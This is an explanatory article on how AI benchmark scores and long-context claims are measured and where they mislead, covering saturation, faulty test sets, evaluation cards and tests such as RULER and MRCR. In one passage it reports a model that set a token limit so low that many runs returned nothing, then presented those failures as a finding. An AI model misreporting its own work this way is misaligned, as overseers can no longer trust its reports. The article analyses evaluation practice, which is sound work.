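Saturation is a problem well before 100%. Epoch AI's capability index treats each benchmark as having a difficulty and a slope, which it estimates by comparing many models' results. A common equation for this kind of index is

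expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is its slope. The information each question provides about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the expected score. That product is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. At 95%, a test therefore needs about five times as many questions to separate two models equally well.

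*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) shows saturation on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. Amin collected published scores for 34 models from ten laboratories, up to March 2026, without rerunning the tests. The top five coding scores were within 1.3 points of each other, a difference of six or seven bugs, which is much smaller than the margin of error on any one score. The same five models were 9.1 points apart on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. Amin also cites Akhtar and colleagues, who found saturation in about half of active benchmarks.

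Amin proposes looking at the relationship between the two tests instead of ranking models on each one. Across the 34 models, the best-fitting line is

predicted GPQA score = 0.513 × SWE-bench score + 46.4

This formula predicts a GPQA score of about 87.9 for Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 80.8 on SWE-bench. The model scored 91.3, so Amin counts it as slightly stronger in reasoning than its coding score suggests. On average, Anthropic's models scored 6.9 points below the formula's predictions and Google's scored 5.5 points above them.

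This may help describe a laboratory's emphasis, but it is an unreliable way to verify claims. Most of the scores come from the laboratories themselves. Raising the reasoning budget also moved GPT-5.4 by 7.8 points relative to the line, more than either company's average distance from it, so a difference in test settings could look like a difference between laboratories.

Some high scores are also hard to interpret because the tests contain mistakes. In February 2026, OpenAI explained why it had stopped using SWE-bench Verified to measure frontier coding. It had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model often failed and found that at least 82 (59.4%) had faulty tests that could reject a correct solution. It also found signs that frontier models had seen some of the tasks or their solutions in training.

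Four months later, Claude Fable 5 was leading the benchmark with 95.0%, according to Digital Applied (2026). That means it failed 25 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 faulty ones. The score alone doesn't show whether it found the solutions the tests expected or remembered them.

Tests of AI agents can accept bad work. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that τ-bench, which simulates customer service, counted empty responses as successes on some tasks, so an agent that did nothing scored 38% on the airline section.

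Even FrontierMath, which expert mathematicians had written and checked, had serious errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected version of June 12 addressed errors in 42% of them, repairing 135 and removing 12. The errors were easy to miss when models failed nearly every problem, because one more failure was unlikely to make anyone suspect the answer key. Scores from before and after the correction aren't directly comparable, which is another reason to name the version.

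Epoch AI has also begun to review other organisations' benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October it graded one as verified and three as flawed, and couldn't judge four others because there was too little information. Eight reviews are too few to estimate how common flaws are, but it is striking that half couldn't be judged.

### When a tie on the index hides a 17-point gap

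Combining many benchmarks reduces the damage from any one bad test, but it also hides differences between models. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that Astra scored 166 on Epoch AI's overall index and Fable 5.1 scored 164. Astra had a record 170 in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led in software engineering by 167 to 164. By late October, Epoch AI's newsletter listed Fable 5.1 at 166. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low overall score despite being very capable in its own field.

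Another weakness of most benchmarks is that they include only tasks that are easy to grade. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) describes how Epoch AI addressed this by testing six models on its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research. Staff graded the output by the standards they use for colleagues. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely automate the task. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%.

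Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of work the models submitted, so the 65% figure doesn't mean they could do 65% of the jobs. In one experiment, Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. An automatic grader that only checked whether the report contained a finding might have missed the mistake.

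Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 averaged 82% on Epoch AI's work and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie at the top of the capability index. None of the six models tested met the standard for employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better human work.

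The gap is good evidence that models with equal index scores can differ in practical usefulness, but weaker evidence that Fable 5.2 is better at work in general. The October round had only 11 tasks, all from one research organisation, so unusual results on two or three could move an average a lot. Epoch AI also removes tasks that models can already do. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. This keeps the test hard, but later scores can understate progress as a result.

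Another test of professional work ranked the same two models in the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and finance, but found it weak at software engineering. Kan and colleagues chose fields where they expect frontier models to be most valuable, while Epoch AI chose tasks from its own everyday work. For a buyer, how closely the tasks resemble their own work matters more than which model came first.

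Expert grading is slow, so other groups are trying to test real work automatically. Agents' Last Exam turns projects that professionals have completed into tasks with objective grading, according to the newsletter *AI #172*. Fable 5 performed about as well on it as GPT-5.5 but cost about $15.70 per task, compared with $3.80 for GPT-5.5. Automatic grading makes such results easier to reproduce, but it can miss the judgement and presentation that Epoch AI's staff noticed.

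### Standard reporting

Readers often can't check a claim because nobody has published the test settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how common this is across about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. It checked each result for the minimum information needed to run the test again. For ordinary tests, this was the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and the limit on output length. For agents, it also included the scaffold and the limits on the run.

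At least one of these items was missing from 96.5% of the model-benchmark pairs. For 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers supplied none of the basic settings and the outsiders supplied 16.6% of them.

Outside confirmation was also rare, since 98.2% of the pairs had a result from only one party. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. These cases may not be typical, because people are more likely to retest a model whose score they doubt. The threshold also ignores test size, and two runs of a 41-question test could easily differ by more than 5 points by chance.

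An evaluation card puts the available information about a result in one place. It records which benchmark, section and scoring rule produced a score. For a claim that GPT-5 got 99.4% on "MATH", for example, the card shows that the score comes from the advanced section of a particular 500-question version. It also shows which settings are missing, whether the developer or an outsider reported the score, and where reports disagree. A plain-language version for officials and other readers who don't run tests themselves leaves out technical detail.

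Software fills in most of the card from existing sources, which is sensible because developers have often ignored forms that require extra work. But software can't recover settings that a laboratory never published. The card also omits some things that can change a score, such as the hardware and the random numbers used in a run, and even a complete card can describe a contaminated or badly designed test. Reuel and colleagues chose not to give grades or a pass mark, so a laboratory that keeps its settings secret faces no penalty beyond a visible gap beside its score.

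## How claims about context windows are checked

A model's context window is the largest number of tokens it accepts at once. In late 2026 the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI accepted about 1 million tokens, very roughly 750,000 English words. Anyone can test whether a service accepts an input of the advertised length, but buyers also want to know how much of that text the model can use, which this test doesn't show.

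### Three lengths behind one number

Suppose a company uploads 900,000 tokens of old contracts and the service accepts them all. The model might reliably find a particular clause only in inputs of up to 500,000 tokens, and reliably compare clauses from different contracts only in inputs of up to 100,000. All three numbers describe how much the model can read, but laboratories usually advertise only the length the service accepts.

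A model's output has its own limit. OpenAI lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra, with at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. Claude Fable 5.1 has a 1-million-token window and the same output limit, according to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026). Both models can therefore read a 900,000-token archive, but neither can return a corrected copy in one answer.

Chat products and coding tools may offer a smaller context window than the API. When Anthropic made the 1-million-token window of Claude Opus 4.6 generally available, Claude Code enabled it by default for Max, Team and Enterprise customers, while Pro subscribers had to turn it on with a command, according to AI Insight Log's *Opus 4.6 Unlocks Full 1M‑Token Context*. OpenAI warns that its published scores come from its research environment or the API, and that ChatGPT's answers may differ slightly.

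Some claims about length describe tasks that run beyond a single context window. At the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that the model stays focused "across millions of tokens" in long tasks, which is more than its window holds. It does this partly by keeping notes. In OpenAI's Codex software, Astra can similarly write notes and search earlier windows after they fill up. Performance on such tasks depends on the notes and search software as well as the model, so it isn't evidence of how much the model can read at once.

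### Why a model accepts more than it can use

Language models use a mechanism called attention to decide which earlier tokens matter for the next one. The model gives each earlier token a score, and the software converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. If one relevant token has a score of s and n irrelevant tokens each have a score of 0, then

weight of the relevant token = e^s / (e^s + n)

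A relevant token with a score of 10 gets about 69% of the weight among 10,000 irrelevant tokens, but about 2% among 1 million. Its score would have to rise to about 14.6 to get back to 69%. Real models repeat this calculation many times in parallel and in successive layers, so they can compensate to some extent, but a longer input always adds more tokens that compete for weight.

Models also need information about each token's position. Many use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which rotates the numbers representing a token by an angle that depends on its position. The attention score between two tokens then depends partly on how far apart they are. Training on inputs of up to 32,000 tokens does not cover the angles that correspond to a distance of 100,000 tokens.

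Developers can stretch the encoding. In the simplest method, they divide every position by four, so that an input of 128,000 tokens produces only angles within the range the model saw in training on 32,000. This makes neighbouring tokens harder to tell apart, and the model usually needs more training to adjust.

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on inputs of 4,000 to 128,000 tokens and found that scores dropped abruptly when inputs were longer than those the models had trained on. DBRX, with a claimed window of 32,000 tokens, scored 63.1% at that length and 2.4% at twice that length.

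Training on long inputs helps, but good examples are scarce. Most documents are much shorter than a million tokens, and even a long book contains few passages that require remembering a detail from hundreds of pages earlier. Hsieh and colleagues compared versions of one model trained on inputs of different lengths. On inputs of 256,000 tokens, the version trained on up to 1 million tokens did worse than the one trained on up to 512,000, probably because it had too little training to adjust to its new position settings.

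### The tests, from easiest to hardest

The simplest test is the needle in a haystack, in which the tester hides a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asks about it. In one version, the tester hides "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345" in a text made up of essays and asks for the number. Nearly all the models that Hsieh and colleagues tested in 2024 did almost perfectly on the basic version.

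A perfect score on a needle-in-a-haystack test means little, because the question repeats the needle's words and the needle stands out from the text around it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) adds that the needle is only a single sentence and that the task is a poor stand-in for real work. Failing the test shows that a model can't use its full window, but a model that passes may still fail at almost every other task.

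RULER is a harder test with 13 tasks, and Hsieh and colleagues ran 500 examples of each at every length. In some tasks, the text contains several needles. In another, it contains scattered statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, and the model has to list every variable equal to 12345. In others, the model has to find the most common words in a long list or answer a question using one document among many.

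Developers claimed windows of at least 32,000 tokens for all 17 models, but only about half performed satisfactorily at that length. On a word-counting task, the open model Yi-34B often stopped counting when given the longest inputs. At 128,000 tokens, more than 80% of its output on the task was copied from the example in its instructions. These results are historical, since none of the models is current. The test also has limits. Its tasks are artificial, its scores don't show whether the position of a fact matters, and Hsieh and colleagues couldn't verify that the scores predict performance on real documents.

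The multi-round coreference (MRCR) test uses a long conversation with many similar requests. A user might ask for eight different poems about the sea, and the model then has to reproduce the sixth. Searching for "poem about the sea" doesn't help much because it matches all eight, so the model has to keep track of their order.

*Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) reports that on the eight-needle version of MRCR, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% at 1 million tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% between 512,000 and 1 million, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5% at 1 million. All three had windows of about the same size. But MRCR mostly measures finding and copying, so a good score doesn't show that a model can draw a conclusion from what it finds.

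NoLiMa, short for "no literal matching", removes the words shared by the question and the hidden sentence, or needle. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

NoLiMa's reliance on outside knowledge is also its weakness, because a model that lacks that knowledge can fail however short the text is. According to Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), 72.4% of the test's pairs need such knowledge. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the small open model Qwen2.5-7B scored only 36.7% on inputs of 4,000 tokens.

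In Graphwalks, the input is a long list of connections between points with meaningless names, such as "a3 leads to 7f". The model might have to list every point that leads directly to 7f, or start at a3 and list all the points it can reach in exactly two steps. Almost any line in the input could matter. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of listed points that are correct) and recall (the share of correct points that the model listed):

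F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the correct answer has 16 points and a model lists ten, eight of them correct, its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5 and its F1 is about 0.62.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 91.1 out of 100 on the step-by-step search at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at 1 million, according to Agentpedia, a blog that relays figures from Anthropic's system card. Chroma points out that a longer input in this test means a larger graph, which makes the problem harder, so the 11.7-point drop can't be attributed entirely to difficulty handling length.

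Question sets about long documents come closest to ordinary work. LongBench v2, from December 2024, consists of multiple-choice questions about long texts. These are easy to grade, but a model can score about 25% by guessing among the four options. AA-LCR, which Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced in August 2025, requires models to work out answers that don't appear in any single place. An invented example is "In which of these eight quarterly reports did profit fall although sales rose?"

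Artificial Analysis wrote 100 questions for AA-LCR, each with about 100,000 tokens of documents. Moonshot's Kimi K3 leads *AA-LCR v1.1* with 88.7%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 88.3% and the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro with 86.3%. With 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of about 6 points, so the order of the top three could be due to chance. The documents fill only a tenth of a 1-million-token window, so a high score is no evidence of how well a model uses the rest.

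### Effective context length

Effective context length is the longest tested input at which a model still scores above a stated threshold on a stated test. Hsieh and colleagues use a model's average score on the RULER test and set the threshold at 85.6%, the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens.

Take an invented model with an advertised window of 1 million tokens:

| Input length (tokens) | Score | Above 85.6%? |
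|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 95% | Yes |
| 32,000 | 93% | Yes |
| 128,000 | 90% | Yes |
| 256,000 | 84% | No |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | No |

The model's effective length is 128,000 tokens, about 13% of the advertised window. With a threshold of 80%, it would be 256,000, and with a threshold of 92%, only 32,000. The result also depends on which lengths are tested. If the score falls in a straight line between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, it crosses the 85.6% threshold at about 222,000, but confirming that would require testing near that length.

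A small difference in a real score can have the same effect. A version of Llama 3 that the company GradientAI extended to a claimed 1 million tokens scored 85.4% on RULER at 32,000 tokens. Because that was 0.2 points below the threshold, Hsieh and colleagues list its effective length as 16,000 tokens, although the gap is well within the margin of error.

A fixed threshold also penalises models that are weak at every length. The model LWM scored 82.3% on the shortest inputs and 65.0% at 128,000 tokens, while Mistral 7B fell from 93.6% to 13.8%. Mistral's effective length is 16,000 tokens and LWM's is below 4,000, although LWM's score fell much less. An alternative is to require a share of the model's own score on short inputs, such as 85%.

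The choice of test can affect the result even more than the choice of threshold. The table below applies both kinds of threshold to scores from *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation*, which tested two small Qwen models on one of RULER's question-answering tasks and on NoLiMa. Lengths are in thousands of tokens (K).

| Model and test | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | Effective length at 85.6% | Effective length at 85% of the 4K score |
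|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER questions | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 | 71.4 | 4K | 32K |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 | Not tested | Below 4K | 8K |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER questions | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 | 69.8 | Below 4K | 32K |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 | Not tested | Below 4K | 4K |

The effective length of Qwen2.5-7B is 32,000, 8,000, 4,000 or less than 4,000 tokens, depending on the test and the threshold. An effective length given without its test and threshold is therefore no more informative than the advertised window.

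### What happens as inputs get longer

A model may do worse on a long input because the question is harder rather than because the text is longer. To separate the two, Chroma's July 2025 study of 18 models kept each question the same and changed only the amount of irrelevant text around it. Performance fell with length in every experiment. It fell faster when the question had less in common with the passage containing the answer, even though the better models could answer the same questions in short texts.

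Chroma also added distractors, sentences that resemble the answer but are wrong. One question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate. The correct sentence recommended writing every week, and a distractor gave a college professor's advice to write every day. One distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the drop grew as the input got longer. Claude models tended to decline to answer when unsure, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer.

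A more realistic experiment used 306 questions about a user's past chats. Models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomatoes. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly answered that the history didn't contain the dates.

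All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding text than when the text made sense. This is surprising, because a planted sentence ought to stand out more in a coherent essay. Chroma offers no firm explanation, but the result is a reason not to assume that models read as people do.

Chroma sells software that finds relevant passages for models, so it benefits if customers believe long inputs work badly. But it published its code, and the pattern also appears in studies by others. *UNREAL* (2026) found that passages a search system had picked as similar to the question reduced NoLiMa scores more than random passages did. On another set of tasks, a model that read only selected passages did better than one that read everything.

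Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, asked whether models would still do worse on longer inputs if they found everything they needed. They put all the evidence for a problem at the start of the input and the question at the end, with irrelevant text in between. They separately checked retrieval by having the model recite the evidence word for word.

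Du and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly from 30,000-token inputs, about as many as from short ones, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Across five models and several kinds of task, they report performance losses of 13.9% to 85% even when retrieval was perfect.

Du and colleagues next tried to separate the causes of the decline. They replaced the irrelevant text with blank spaces, and scores still fell. They then blocked two small open models from attending to the filler, so that only the distance between evidence and question changed. With 30,000 blocked tokens, the models still lost between 7.9 and 50 points. The position encoding or a lack of long training examples probably explains that loss, since the filler could not compete for attention. Distance isn't the whole explanation, though, because scores also fell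 by up to 20 points when the researchers put the blank spaces before the evidence and kept the question right next to it.

The larger commercial models of the time held up better. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics problems and Gemini 2.0 gained 6. The Claude results deserve less weight because Du and colleagues' table has identical rows for Claude on two unrelated tasks, probably a copying mistake. The table also shows Claude falling to 14.6% on four-option questions, below the 25% expected from guessing, so Claude may often have failed to answer in the expected form.

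*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) takes the opposite position. It uses NoLiMa-style texts of up to 1 million characters, perhaps 250,000 tokens, and requires models to cite the sentence that supports each answer. The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because Du and colleagues deliberately made retrieval as easy as possible to measure what else goes wrong. When the evidence is hidden among similar passages, failing to find it may well be the larger problem.

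### Llama 4 Scout's 10 million tokens

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Scout with a claimed context window of 10 million tokens, ten times that of GPT-4.1, which came out the same month. Meta said in its launch announcement that it had trained Scout on inputs of up to 256,000 tokens. The claim therefore relied on the model handling inputs 39 times as long as any it was trained on. Meta supported it mainly with a needle-in-a-haystack test and a measure of how well the model predicted very long stretches of code.

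The model may accept 10 million tokens, as claimed, but few users could use that many. The software stores intermediate results for every token it has read. If these need 200 kilobytes per token, an invented but plausible figure, 10 million tokens need 2 terabytes, the full memory of 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Anyone can host a model with published weights, so the window a customer gets depends on how much memory the host is willing to provide.

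Very little evidence supports the claim that Scout can use 10 million tokens. A needle test shows at most that the model can find a sentence that stands out. Chroma mentions Scout's context window but didn't test the model, and even Astra's published long-input scores stop at 1 million tokens.

Results for earlier models give reason to doubt Scout's claim. RULER tested four models with claimed windows of 1 million tokens. One had an effective length below 4,000 tokens, another reached 16,000, a third reached 64,000, and the fourth exceeded 128,000, the longest length tested. Qwen2, which was trained on sequences of 32,000 tokens, scored 94.1% at that length but 53.7% at four times that length. Scout's design may handle inputs beyond its training length better than Qwen2's did, but its claimed window is 39 times its training length. RULER's software can generate inputs of any length, so a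 laboratory making such a claim could easily publish results for harder tasks.

### Scores of current models

The eight-needle version of MRCR has the longest run of comparable results near 1 million tokens. The table combines figures from the laboratories with figures relayed by blogs. The weakest source is CodingFleet, which attributes the same 26.3% score to Gemini 3.1 Pro in its text and to Gemini 3 Deep Think in its table.

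| Model | Release | Score | Length | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 24.5% | 1M | Secondhand, *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 76% or 78.3% | 1M | Company figures, relayed by *Long Context Benchmarks* and AI Insight Log |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 26.3% | 1M | Secondhand, CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36.6% | 512K to 1M | Secondhand, *Long Context Benchmarks* |
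| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 32.2% | 1M | Secondhand, CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 74.0% | 1M | Secondhand, CodingFleet |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 73.8% | 512K to 1M | Company figure, OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.3% | 512K to 1M | Company figure, OpenAI |

OpenAI's models improved greatly in six months. Astra's score also falls much less as inputs grow, from 100% in the 256,000-to-512,000 range to 96.3% in the 512,000-to-1-million range, while GPT-5.6 Sol's falls from 91.5% to 73.8%. The programmer Simon Willison suggested that OpenAI may have overcome a long-standing problem. That looks right for finding and copying text, though OpenAI ran the test itself and reports each model's best score at any level of reasoning effort.

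Progress at Anthropic was less steady. Opus 4.7 did much worse than Opus 4.6 on this test, and longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* also reports that it was worse at finding several needles in long inputs. A customer who upgraded for better coding could have got a model that was worse at searching long documents.

Anthropic's later results are on Graphwalks. At 1 million tokens, Opus 4.8 scored 68.1 on the step-by-step search and Mythos 5 scored 79.4. On the easier task of listing the points that lead directly to a given point, they scored 83.3 and 97.5. These are company figures too. The Mythos 5 scores should largely hold for Fable 5, which is the same model with stricter safeguards.

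The companies' latest figures don't allow a direct comparison. OpenAI's launch table leaves the MRCR cells for Claude and Gemini empty, and none of these results covers Gemini 4. The Gemini scores in the table are from models that Google has since replaced, so they can't show whether Google has closed the gap.

*MLCR-AA*, an independent comparison by Artificial Analysis, tests models on long medical records. They have to combine information from many fragmented documents, as insurance reviewers do. Fable 5.2 has the highest pass rate, at 43.9%, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both have 41.7%. Sonnet 5.5 has the highest completeness score, at 64.8%, which suggests that many answers contain much of the required information but aren't good enough to pass.

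The gap between how much text a model accepts and how much it can find information in has therefore narrowed sharply, at least for OpenAI's best model. The evidence on reasoning is weaker. Even the best models fail more than half of the medical tasks, but the test has no short version of the same questions, so nobody can tell how many failures come from length and how many from the difficulty of the medicine.

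### A test for one's own documents

A user can avoid that problem by asking the same questions with short and long inputs. The user needs documents they know well, but no special software.

1. Choose the product for the test, since a chat service and an API may have different limits. Record the exact model name and the reasoning setting. Count tokens with the provider's own tool, and leave room for the answer.

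2. Write about 40 questions with known answers. Some should use the document's own words, some should use different words, and some should require combining facts from two or three places. Add a few extra questions that the documents don't answer, to see whether the model invents something.

3. Ask each answerable question with only the relevant pages. Drop the ones the model gets wrong, since they are too hard at any length. Then run the rest again, because the model may have got some right by luck, and use this second score as the baseline.

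4. Repeat the questions with the same pages inside longer inputs, for example 30,000, 100,000, 300,000 and 900,000 tokens. Fill the extra space with similar documents, such as other contracts or earlier drafts. Random text would make the test too easy. Put the relevant pages near the start in some runs and in the middle or near the end in others. Start a new conversation for each question so that earlier answers don't help.

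5. Ask the model to quote the passages it used and say where they are. If it quotes the wrong passage, it failed to find the evidence. If it quotes the right one and still answers wrongly, it failed to use it.

6. Decide in advance how much loss is acceptable. If the baseline is 38 correct answers and the user accepts 90% of that, the model needs at least 35. With scores of 37 at 100,000 tokens, 35 at 300,000 and 26 at 900,000, its effective length for these documents is 300,000. A difference of one or two answers could easily be luck, so repeat the test near the limit with new questions.

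At Astra's standard price of $10 per million input tokens, a test of 40 questions at 900,000 tokens each costs about $360, before any saving from reusing stored input. Because the longest inputs are the most expensive, it makes sense to start with shorter ones and stop once the score is clearly too low.

If the model does badly on long inputs, the user can ask it to copy out the relevant passages, then ask the question in a new conversation that contains only those passages. Du and colleagues tried this with a small Mistral model on mathematics problems of about 26,000 tokens, and its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on RULER questions because it had lost less accuracy on long inputs. The method works only if the model finds the right passages, which the user will already have checked with the quotations from step 5.
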